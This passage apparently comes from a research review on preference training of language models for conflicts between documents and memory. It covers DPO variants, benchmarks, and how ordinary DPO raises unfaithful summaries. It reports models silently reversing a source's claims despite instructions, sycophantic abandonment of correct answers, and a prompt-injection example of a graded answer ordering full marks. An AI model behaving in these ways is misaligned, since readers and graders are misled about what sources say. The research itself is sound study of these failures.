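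The number of updates may have made the damage worse. Every DPO run had 300 steps, so if the misleading-only run used the same questions, it repeated each misleading pair about four times as often as SCOPE did.

### What the rejected answers added

SFT and SCOPE started from the same models and used the same prompts and chosen answers, so this is one of the fairer comparisons of SFT with preference training. The two methods resisted misleading contexts about equally well. With Qwen3-4B, the flip rate was 17.4 percent for SFT and 16.3 percent for SCOPE, and with Llama it was 20.4 percent for SFT and 20.6 percent for SCOPE.

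The rejected answers made more difference to the other results. With Llama, SFT lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on clean questions and 5.0 points with correct contexts, whereas SCOPE raised both. Across the four versions, SCOPE's lead over SFT averaged 3.8 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues trained each model only once and give approximate error margins for the SFT results, so the lead with Qwen3-4B could easily be noise.

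The warning prompt had a lower flip rate than misleading-only DPO with both models, and with Qwen3-4B its rate was within two points of SCOPE's.

Sun and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on different selections of pairs to find out which ones mattered. Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched ones raised the flip rate from 16.3 to 23.6 percent. Leaving out any one of the clean, correct or irrelevant versions had much smaller effects, usually a point or two of accuracy. Removing the correct-context pairs lowered the flip rate slightly, to 15.7 percent, but also reduced accuracy on all four versions.

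### Judgement or steadiness?

Sun and colleagues conclude that SCOPE teaches selective trust, but its preference pairs don't require it. The same true answer is preferred to the same false one in all four versions. Suppose training could only increase the model's preference for the true answer by the same amount g in every context. The margin would be g on every pair and the average loss would be log(1 + e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g grows. A model can therefore satisfy every pair by working out the answer for itself and sticking to it. This works even on the correct-context pairs, because the chosen answer is usually one the model reached with no context.

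In KnowPO and RPO, by contrast, the preferred source changes, so a fixed leaning towards documents or memory can't satisfy all the pairs.

The trained models may not have learned what the pairs required. One way to check is to compare each model's accuracy with and without a context. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Gain from a correct context | Loss from a misleading context |
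|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| | SFT | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| | SCOPE | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| | SFT | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| | SCOPE | 8.0 | 8.9 |

SCOPE clearly didn't make the models deaf to context. Llama kept most of the benefit of correct contexts while the harm from misleading ones fell by about two fifths. SFT reduced both effects more. (Qwen3-4B had little room to gain, since it already answered almost 95 percent of the clean questions.)

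This pattern could reflect steadiness rather than selective trust. A steady model keeps its answer when it is sure and follows the context when it is unsure, without assessing the source. A misleading context can do harm only on questions the model would otherwise get right, and a correct one can help only on those it would get wrong. A steady model will therefore lose less to misleading contexts and still gain from correct ones.

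MIST can't separate these explanations, because its correct and misleading contexts match in style, source and confidence. They differ only in whether they agree with an answer the model can work out. This design sensibly stops a model from scoring well by spotting superficial cues, but a test of whether models judge sources would need sources that differ in reliability.

A model still benefits from holding to its own answer when it can solve the problem. After SCOPE, Qwen3-4B calculated the price per unit in the question about packs and chose the pack of 24. It corrected 188 of its 331 original flips. In one of the remaining failures, it had to split a $100 restaurant bill, plus 7 percent tax and a 20 percent tip, among five people. It could do the calculation without help but still adopted a wrong figure from a plausible search snippet.

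Sticking to its own answer is riskier for a model when its knowledge is out of date. Qwen3-4B had already given about 94 percent of its chosen answers without context, and Llama 62 percent. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* warns that training on many answers a model already knows can strengthen its reliance on memory. Every MIST question must be answerable without its context, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model trained with SCOPE would accept the news about Harris.

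### Training the choice of source

Huang and colleagues train the model more directly to compare sources, using pairs of arguments instead of pairs of answers. When the model's answer from memory is wrong, they give it a correct context, ask it to explain why the context is right, and use that explanation as the chosen response. They then tell the model, falsely, that its memory was right and the context wrong, and use the resulting argument as the rejected response. When the answer from memory is right, they reverse the roles of the two sources.

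A model that always favours the same source can't satisfy both kinds of preference pair, and the chosen response must explain why it trusts one source over the other. The method, CR-DPO, adds an SFT term to the DPO loss. It improved Llama-3-8B by 8.9 percent on average, including on datasets it hadn't trained on. Stronger models benefited from this kind of reasoning without further training. Prompting GPT-4o to consider both sources raised its accuracy by up to 24.2 points compared with giving it only the context.

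Sometimes a model should use neither source and abstain. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that supports an answer and one that doesn't, and tests whether the model answers with the first and abstains with the second. Most of the 39 models it tested had a strong bias towards answering. A model can't pass this test by giving the same response in every context, as it can with MIST. However, the test requires a model to notice missing evidence rather than false evidence.

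### When the user wants the document's answer

Whether a model should follow its context depends on what the user wants as well as on whether the context is true. A user who asks what a contract or a historical pamphlet claims wants the document's answer, even if it is false. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore argue against any fixed policy in *When Context Misleads*. A model that always trusts its context will repeat the errors in it, while always discounting the context frustrates users who want a faithful report.

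Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts each word's probability as the model writes. It computes three sets of probabilities: one from the user's full prompt, one from a prompt to follow the context, and one from prompts without the context. It combines them as

p_final ∝ p_user × (p_context / p_memory)^λ.

A positive λ favours the context and a negative one favours memory. Suppose the context answer has a probability of 0.6 under the user's prompt, 0.9 under the context-following prompt and 0.2 under the prompts without context, and the memory answer has the remaining probability in each case. The context answer's final probability is then 0.9 with λ at 0.5 and 0.2 with λ at −0.5.

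The value of λ depends on how far the two sources disagree, how confident the model is with each, and what the user asked for. The method starts with a preference for the context of 0.9 if the instruction is to follow it strictly, or 0.3 if it is to find the truth. A separate check skips this process and returns the memory answer when the model strongly prefers it, gives it consistently across several prompts, and doesn't favour the context answer under the user's own prompt.

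Jin and colleagues tested five models on the same questions and contexts under both instructions. When the context was false and the models were told to find the truth, accuracy rose by as much as 65.4 points over ordinary RAG. The models also followed the context at least as well as before when told to do so.

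## Does the training transfer, and what does it cost?

KnowPO and Context-DPO both improved results on questions from outside their training data. Supervised fine-tuning also transfers, and it produced most of KnowPO's gain on medical questions. The measured side effects were small, but the checks for them were narrow, and relying more on documents can harm performance on kinds of tasks that neither study tested.

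### Medical questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether KnowPO's training carried over to a specialist subject, medicine. They sampled 4,000 questions from CMB, a question set that covers the work of physicians, nurses, technicians and pharmacists, and built contexts from medical documents and facts. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Adherence | Noise robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
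| Baichuan2-7B | None | 58.69 | 10.66 |
| | SFT | 95.66 | 23.70 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 96.23 | 24.12 |
| Llama2-13B | None | 60.95 | 8.21 |
| | SFT | 83.88 | 16.53 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 87.46 | 21.24 |

SFT had already brought Baichuan2-7B's adherence close to the maximum, so DPO could add little. Llama2-13B had more room to improve, and DPO raised its adherence by 3.6 points and its noise robustness by 4.7. On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, Baichuan2-7B had gained far more adherence from DPO, so the results for the two models are inconsistent on whether DPO helps more with unfamiliar subjects.

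Adherence was higher on CMB than on SQuAD 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to CMB's easier contexts. Noise robustness transferred less well. The full training raised it by about 13 points for both models on CMB, compared with 29 and 33 points on SQuAD 2.0, and the trained models still kept their memory answer less than a quarter of the time.

### Edited facts

Bi and colleagues tested Context-DPO on MQuAKE, a set of questions that each require several facts. Each prompt states one false fact, called an edit, and the model has to answer as if it were true. For example, the question might be "What is the capital of the country that Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen of?" If the edit is "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", the right answer is Ottawa. The edit supplies only one step, so the model has to remember that Kushner is Ivanka Trump's husband and that Ottawa is Canada's capital.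 A model that had only learned to copy names from its context would answer "Canada".

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Context-DPO, with one, three or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 67.3 → 72.6 | 68.1 → 76.5 | 74.5 → 80.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 56.8 → 71.3 | 63.8 → 79.7 | 67.9 → 82.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6 → 74.2 | 55.9 → 77.8 | 58.4 → 82.3 |
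| Qwen2-7B | 61.0 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 78.6 | 71.3 → 81.8 |

Every score rose by 5 to 24 points. The trained Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2 models did better with one example than their untrained versions did with five.

The test is closer to the training data than it looks, though. In three of the four worked examples that Bi and colleagues print, the edit is worded like ConFiQA's sentence templates, with phrases such as "is a citizen of" and "is owned by". Context-DPO's chosen answers consist of such sentences, so the models were trained to treat false statements in this form as true. The comparison also has no SFT model, so it can't show that the transfer depends on preference pairs. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested Context-DPO in ordinary retrieval.

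### Does DPO transfer better than SFT?

Results on related tasks are mixed. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ways of keeping a model's text factually consistent with its source. On test data like the training data, DPO scored higher than SFT with all three models, by up to 1.1 points out of 100. But averaged over 11 other datasets, DPO scored lower than SFT with two of the three models, and all three differences were under one point.

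SFT alone can also transfer well. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the training data came from altered versions of public documents. On tasks based on fictional material, SFT raised accuracy from 17.5 to 31.1 percent, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised it only to 32.9 percent.

The best result for DPO comes from speech recognition, where a recogniser can use its transcript of earlier speech as context, though that transcript may contain errors. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) tested this on LibriSpeech recordings, which were not used in training. One SFT model had an average error rate of 7.32 percent, no better than the 7.31 percent of a model without context, and DPO reduced this to about 7.0 percent. With a longer history, SFT's error rate rose to 8.16 percent while DPO's stayed near 7.0. DPO seems to have trained the recogniser not to repeat its earlier mistakes.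 This resembles ignoring a bad document, but the recogniser can check its context against the audio, whereas a model answering a factual question has no such check.

### Truthfulness without documents

A model that learns to prefer planted falsehoods might also become less truthful when it answers without a document. Bi and colleagues tested this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and politics. On the MC1 measure, a model succeeds if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of four or five wrong ones. MC2 and MC3 compare several correct answers with the wrong ones.

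| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 32.90 → 31.72 | 50.29 → 48.13 | 24.04 → 23.38 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.76 → 41.37 | 59.36 → 59.80 | 31.79 → 30.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.69 → 52.67 | 69.92 → 68.05 | 39.50 → 38.93 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.84 → 42.98 | 61.11 → 61.79 | 32.74 → 32.54 |

Scores changed by no more than 1 percent on average, so Bi and colleagues conclude that the training has no negative impact. The 1 percent figure is correct for each measure averaged over the four models, but rises in some models offset falls in others. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B got worse on all three measures, by averages of 1.3 and 1.5 points. Mistral's fall of 2.02 points on MC1 is about 16 questions, which could be chance. Bi and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction, which would help show whether it was.

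The multiple-choice format has a known weakness. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could in theory reach 79.6 percent without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a revised version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They explain that a model can use shortcuts such as picking the odd one out when it sees all the options together, whereas the original method scores each answer's probability. Bi and colleagues probably used the original method, since their other two measures are normally calculated from probabilities, so the weakness may matter little here.

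TruthfulQA's bigger limitation is that it tests misconceptions, not general knowledge. A model could forget who directed a film or get worse at arithmetic without scoring lower. *GRACE* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to answer from evidence or abstain, includes a broader test. On 11 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, Qwen3-4B scored 66.0 percent before training and 66.1 or 67.6 percent afterwards, depending on the training data. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues report a comparable test for their methods. Bi and colleagues also did not test whether Context-DPO increases contextual overinclusion, the obvious risk of training only on ignorance pairs.

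### Do models absorb the planted answers?

Zhang and colleagues looked for a more direct kind of damage by asking the trained models questions without documents and counting how often the reply matched the conflicting answer from the training data.

| Model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 3.65% | 4.70% |
| Llama2-13B | 3.51% | 4.31% |

They conclude that the models retained almost none of the conflicting knowledge. The rates are low but not obviously negligible. If the check covered all 11,000 conflicting examples, 4.70 percent would be about 500 answers.

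Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the untrained models. The untrained rate should be close to zero if they used the same prompt and the model answered consistently, because a conflicting answer differs from the original memory answer. Most of the matches may therefore reflect changes in what the models say from memory. Some of those changes could be improvements, because some of the conflicting answers are true. Separate counts for true and invented answers would show how many falsehoods the models had learned.

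The check also misses answers that changed to something other than the planted answer. If a model named the right city before training and now names a wrong city that isn't the planted one, it has lost knowledge, but the match rate doesn't rise. Comparing accuracy without documents before and after training would detect this.

### What changed inside the models

Both studies also looked for changes in the models that might explain the higher scores. Zhang and colleagues measured Baichuan2-7B's confidence in its answers from memory as the average log-probability of the words it produced without documents, and grouped RGB's questions by that confidence. Before training, the model was generally less likely to follow a document when it was more confident in its own answer, as in ClashEval. After KnowPO, this relationship was still present but much weaker.

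The link between the model's confidence and its failures to follow the context was bound to weaken somewhat once adherence rose. On RGB's 200 conflicting contexts, the untrained model failed to give the context answer 70 times and the trained model only 13 times, so there were few failures left to predict from confidence. The link could weaken in the same way whether training made the model less confident, better at reading the context or just more likely to copy from it.

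Bi and colleagues measured the scores that the models gave to words from the context answer on 2,000 MQuAKE questions. An algorithm found where the context answer and the memory answer first differed. If the two answers were "United States" and "United Kingdom", for example, it skipped "United" and recorded the score at the next word. After Context-DPO, the average score of these context words rose by between 16.8 and 21.0 points, depending on the model, and they were more often the model's top choice.

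This analysis is better seen as a more detailed measurement of the improvement, although Bi and colleagues say it uncovers the internal mechanisms behind it. A token's score is the last thing the model computes before choosing a word, so a higher score doesn't show which part of the network changed. The model might extract more from the passage, recall its own answer less strongly, or do both as before but resolve the conflict between them differently.

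To identify a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour follows. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on pairs of prompts with the same question and the same false context, where one prompt told the model to use the context and the other told it to ignore the context. They then searched for a single direction in the model's internal state that controlled the choice. If h is the list of numbers that represents the end of the prompt at the model's 16th layer, and u is a direction of length 1, the intervention is

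h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

This replaces the component of h along u with a fixed amount c. Setting c to 6 makes the model answer from the context, and −6 makes it answer from memory. With no written instruction, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer in both settings for 83 percent of questions, compared with 95 percent when the instruction was in the prompt. The same direction worked for 73 percent of questions in the Instruct model without this fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

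A test like this could show how preference training works. Researchers could measure whether Context-DPO shifts a model along this direction, then reverse that shift in the trained model. If the model's adherence to the retrieved evidence fell to its level before training, the shift would be a likely cause of the improvement. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues tried such an intervention.

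### Pairs that teach distrust of images

Training can also shift a model's trust between sources in unintended ways. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim tested models that read both text and images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two passages with different false answers to a question it could answer from memory. One passage was ordinary text and the other was a picture of text. The untrained model usually followed whichever passage came last.

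Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each prompt contained a question and a picture of a passage with a swapped name. The chosen answer was the original, true one, and the rejected answer was the one in the picture. Unlike Context-DPO's pairs, these reward the model for not following its context.

The table shows the gap between how often the model follows the image (I) and how often it follows the text (T), calculated as 100 × (I − T)/(I + T). A gap of zero means it follows both equally often.

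| Order | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | −68.89 | −88.08 |
| Text, then image | +68.47 | +65.57 |

When the text came last, DPO raised the share of these answers that followed the text from 84 to 94 percent. When the image came last, it lowered the share that followed the image only from 84 to 83 percent.

This may be because every rejected answer in the preference pairs came from an image. The model could fit the pairs by relying less on images, without learning to detect false claims. Including pairs that rejected false answers from text would have removed that shortcut.

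SFT did better, reducing the gap from +73.82 to +52.04 with the image last and from −68.97 to −67.07 with the text last. It also made the model follow misleading images less often and accurate ones slightly more often. However, the SFT data included 786 extra examples in which an image and a description disagreed, and the learning rate was twice as high, so the loss function may not explain the difference. The measurements are also rough, since the untrained model's gap with the image last was 73.82 in one comparison and 68.47 in the other, a bigger difference than DPO's 2.9-point reduction.

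### When a task needs memory

Even if training works as intended, greater reliance on context helps only with some tasks. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues include a question about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. The model's memorised answer is fishing, while the passage lists jobs in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The right answer is the listed jobs if the model is told to use only the passage, fishing if it is told to ignore the passage, and both if it is told to combine the two sources.

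Sun and colleagues got the models to rely more on the passage by adding an explanation for its claim, for example that rising education levels had drawn villagers into professional work. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, without and with the explanation, when the passage plausibly contradicted the model's memory.

| Model | Task: use only the passage | Task: use only memory |
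|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 → 42.2 | 18.4 → 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 → 20.2 | 31.6 → 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 → 57.4 | 48.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 25.7 → 4.1 |

The explanation helped four of the five models when they had to use the passage but hurt all five when they had to use memory. With the same facts and passages, Qwen2.5-14B gained 15 points on the passage task and lost 22 on the memory task. Conflict barely affected the models' ability to copy a sentence from the passage, a task that requires almost no knowledge.

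This study changed the passages, not the models' weights, so it can't show how much KnowPO or Context-DPO would harm performance on tasks that need memory. Adherence and noise robustness wouldn't reveal this harm either, because neither tests whether a model can ignore a passage that answers the question.

Tasks that require a model to give both conflicting answers may be the most at risk. When Sun and colleagues supplied two plausible passages that disagreed, four of the open models gave exactly the right set of answers at most 1.3 percent of the time. Context-DPO's preference pairs don't train a model to report such disagreements.

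Sun and colleagues also warn that a model that follows its context blindly may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. This complicates grading answers against a key, one of the more attractive uses of greater adherence. A grader should put the key ahead of what it learned in training, but its context also includes the answer being graded, which may contain an instruction to award full marks.

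## Why can ordinary preference training make models less faithful to a source?

KnowPO and Context-DPO use preference pairs designed to teach models how to handle documents. Developers more often run DPO after SFT to make an assistant more helpful and less harmful, using pairs that cover all sorts of requests. This ordinary preference training can make a model less faithful to a source, especially if the source makes a false or offensive claim. The model's summary sometimes states the opposite of the source's claim without warning the reader.

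### Reporting a claim and endorsing it

A model can accurately report that a study concluded infants should sleep on their stomachs without endorsing that dangerous advice. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still report a claim accurately when it contradicts what they learned in training.

The FaithConflict dataset has 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The confirming document contains a claim that models accept, such as the advice to put infants to sleep on their backs. The opposing document contains one that they reject, such as the advice to put infants to sleep on their stomachs. Of the pairs, 386 concern safety in a broad sense, including health misinformation and social stereotypes. Another 248 concern facts and mathematics,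 and 306 concern contested questions on which models shouldn't have firm beliefs.

Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from successive stages of the same training) to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model judged whether each summary was faithful. In a check of 100 summaries, its judgements always matched the majority view of five human annotators. The main measure is

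gap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents.

The gap is zero if a model's beliefs don't affect how faithfully it summarises. It was positive for all 22 checkpoints, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was close to zero on the contested questions, so the problem seems to arise only when a document contradicts a firm belief.

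### How the gap changes during training

Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are open model families whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
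| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and RLVR removed little of it. In Tulu-3 8B, faithfulness to opposing documents fell from 89.6 to 70.1 percent during DPO, while faithfulness to confirming documents hardly changed (95.9 to 96.2 percent). The model could still summarise, but less reliably when it had grounds to reject the claim.

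The size of the increase depends on what the model has to write. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with other instructions, and the next table shows the gap before and after DPO.

| Task | Tulu-3 8B | Tulu-3 70B | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
| Reason step by step, then summarise | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
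| Answer a question about the conclusion | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Decide whether the document supports the claim | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
| Extract the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap rose fairly consistently, in 17 of the 20 comparisons. But Tulu-3 8B's fourfold increase did not appear in question answering, the task closest to retrieval. There the gap was already large after SFT, and DPO reduced it slightly.

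### Silent inversion

A silent inversion is a summary that reverses the source's claim without any sign of the change. One FaithConflict document reported that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o summarised the study as having found consistent evidence against that claim, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated and to add no judgement.

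The summary is more accurate about radiation than the document is, but it misreports what the study claimed. A reader who wanted to know those claims, perhaps to rebut them, would be misled and have no reason to check.

These inversions became much more common after DPO. On opposing safety documents, they rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent of Tulu-3 70B's summaries and from 10.1 to 37.8 percent of Tulu-3 8B's. The 70B model's share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 percent.

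Zahraei and colleagues' figures for the 70B model don't quite support their argument that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. DPO mainly made the model unfaithful far more often. Hedging on these documents rose slightly, from 2.3 to 4.9 percent, and silent inversions went from about two thirds of the unfaithful summaries after SFT to about three quarters after DPO.

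The formal style of the documents also affects how often models silently invert them. On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses, though they were still often unfaithful, mostly by hedging. With the same kind of prompt, Llama-3.1-70B inverted 27.5 percent of the opposing safety documents in FaithConflict but at most one of the Reddit posts. The FaithConflict rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models silently invert sources in everyday use.

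### Does preference data penalise faithful summaries?

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that a faithful summary of an objectionable claim may be the rejected answer in general preference data, because it looks harmful or unhelpful. DPO would then lower the probability of faithful summaries, just as Context-DPO lowers the probability of answers from the model's memory. They tested this indirectly, using a reward model and a training run without safety data.

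The reward model, released with Tulu 3, scores answers in a way meant to reflect people's preferences. It scored 1,880 pairs of responses written from fixed templates, one faithful and one unfaithful. On safety documents, the faithful response scored higher in 78.6 percent of pairs, whereas the unfaithful one should usually have scored higher if the proposed cause were right in its simplest form. The preference for faithful responses was stronger on contested questions, where they scored higher in 97.4 percent of pairs and by an average margin about four times as large.

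The results by type of claim fit the proposed cause even less well. The reward model preferred the faithful response in about 86 percent of pairs on social stereotypes but only 23 percent on plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If these preferences drove the gap, models should have been least faithful on the factual errors. Yet after DPO, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarised 55.8 percent of the opposing documents on factual errors and only 32.6 percent of those on stereotypes.

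A second comparison, using summaries that models had actually written, found a slight preference for the unfaithful ones on safety documents, but this could easily be chance. The reward model is also only a rough guide to the DPO data, because a GPT model judged the answers in Tulu 3's preference pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

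In the training experiment, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B twice with Tulu 3's SFT and DPO stages, once on all the data and once without examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise acted out of caution. They replaced the removed examples with repeats of the remaining ones to keep both runs the same length. The table gives the gap in points.

| Documents | All data: after SFT | All data: after DPO | No safety data: after SFT | No safety data: after DPO |
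|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.1 | 40.4 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 20.8 | 10.3 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety examples from the training data reduced DPO's effect on safety documents by less than a quarter. DPO increased unfaithfulness on those documents by 18.0 points without the examples and 23.3 with them. Over all documents, the increase was 11.5 points without them and 12.1 with them. The filter was strong enough to matter, since it lowered the model's average score on safety tests after DPO from 80.1 to 48.4. Most of the increase in unfaithfulness must therefore come from something else in the training.

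### Is the algorithm or the data responsible?

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO as an algorithm from the effect of the preferences it learns. Another method trained on the same preferences might have produced the same gap. To find out, researchers would have to train matching models with several algorithms on identical data.

Blank and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a different fault, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. In OLMo-3 7B, the rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO. The preference data contained no clear examples of the behaviour, but in about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic.

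Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6 percent. Six other preference methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Both the data and the use of rejected answers therefore mattered.

Unfaithfulness to sources could spread in a similar way. If the models that wrote the chosen answers tend to correct sources more than those that wrote the rejected answers, DPO could train a model to do the same, even if no pair involved an objectionable document. This would explain why removing the safety data made so little difference. Larger models also tend to have larger gaps (7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 for the 70B version). But nobody has tested this explanation, and unfaithfulness doesn't always increase with sycophancy. DPO slightly reduced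 sycophancy in the released Tulu-3 8B, even though that model's gap quadrupled.

DPO might also widen the gap by making models more confident, since unfaithfulness to a source seems to depend on firm beliefs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that confident errors in Tulu-3 8B rose from 1.16 percent after SFT to 2.79 percent after DPO. This result is only suggestive, because it doesn't show that the added confidence made the model override its sources.

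Other evidence suggests that details of the preference pairs affect how models use context. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) found that SFT made models more likely to use a context that shared words with the question. DPO strengthened this tendency in Llama-3.1-8B and undid it in Llama-3.2-1B, which was trained on different preference data. In both datasets, the chosen answers shared more words with the question than the rejected ones did, but the difference was about four times as large in the 8B model's data. The pattern was less consistent on a fact-checking test.

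### Rebuilding the pairs

The most direct test for conflict training keeps DPO but changes the preference data. Zahraei and colleagues took Tulu-3 8B after SFT and ran DPO on 1,119 pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The table compares this model with the released versions, using a prompt without the usual "You are a helpful assistant" instruction.

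| Measure | After SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO on rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to confirming documents (%) | 94.7 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Faithful to opposing documents (%) | 88.4 | 74.1 | 86.7 |
| Faithful to opposing safety documents (%) | 86.0 | 55.2 | 85.0 |
| Gap (points) | 6.3 | 21.6 | 10.7 |

The rebuilt pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points and avoided most of the harm of ordinary DPO, so DPO doesn't inevitably cause the damage seen in the released model. However, the new model was still slightly less faithful to opposing documents than the SFT model it started from.

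The comparison changed the subject and number of the training pairs as well as which answers DPO preferred. The rebuilt pairs all concerned opposing documents, whereas ordinary preference data cover many tasks, and there were only 1,119 of them, compared with 260,000 in OLMo 3's preference data. Such a short run may have left the SFT model's behaviour on safety documents largely unchanged. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs would test this. Adding the rebuilt pairs to the full preference data would show whether they still help in a realistic training run.

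Zahraei and colleagues did not measure the new model's general ability or safety. A developer would need both measurements before adopting the method, because ordinary DPO is largely meant to improve ability and safety.

### Why conflict training has the opposite effect

DPO itself neither favours nor discourages following a source. Context-DPO's chosen answers always follow the document, but those in general preference data need not. They may be chosen because they are true, polite or well written, and a fluent correction of a false document can be all three.

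*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* shows that purpose-built preference pairs can have a large but narrow effect. It measured the share of answers that matched the context, counting only answers that matched either the context or the model's memory. DPO on ConFiQA's pairs raised this share by 36 to 60 percentage points in five models when the test questions also came from ConFiQA. On CounterFact, another set of false statements, the smallest model improved only from 55.8 to 64.6 percent.

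Training may be adjusting a choice between context and memory that models can already make either way. The same study took Qwen2.5-1.5B before any training on conflicts and measured the difference between its internal state when it followed the context and when it followed memory. Subtracting this difference from the DPO-trained model removed most of the gain from training, and adding it to the original model reproduced 35 percent of the gain. Zahraei and colleagues removed one component of Gemma-3 27B's internal state, which raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30, although they had hand-picked the documents. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they may not have found the same mechanism.

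Conflict training may not stop a model from rewriting passages that contain stereotypes or dangerous advice, which cause the most trouble here. Bi and colleagues trained and tested Context-DPO on altered facts, such as a film's country of origin. A model is unlikely to treat those as harmful, so any gains in following them may not carry over to harmful passages. The order of training could also matter, since a later round of general DPO might undo some of the gains.

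### Reporting the source and adding a doubt

A model can report a source's false claim and also tell the reader that it is false. For example, when asked to summarise a document that links the MMR vaccine to autism, it can report the document's conclusion and add a separate note that the conclusion contradicts established evidence. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful and call it a transparent disclaimer.

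The reader then learns both what the source claims and why it may be wrong. This also works better than a silent correction when the model is wrong, for instance because its knowledge is out of date, since the reader still has the source's claim and can check it.

Most of the models rarely did this. Gemma-3 27B did it most often, in 24.4 percent of its summaries of opposing safety documents. The scoring is a little inconsistent about milder signs of doubt. A summary that changes "confirmed" to "claims" counts as unfaithful, but the judge's instructions allow "claims" if a separate note follows.

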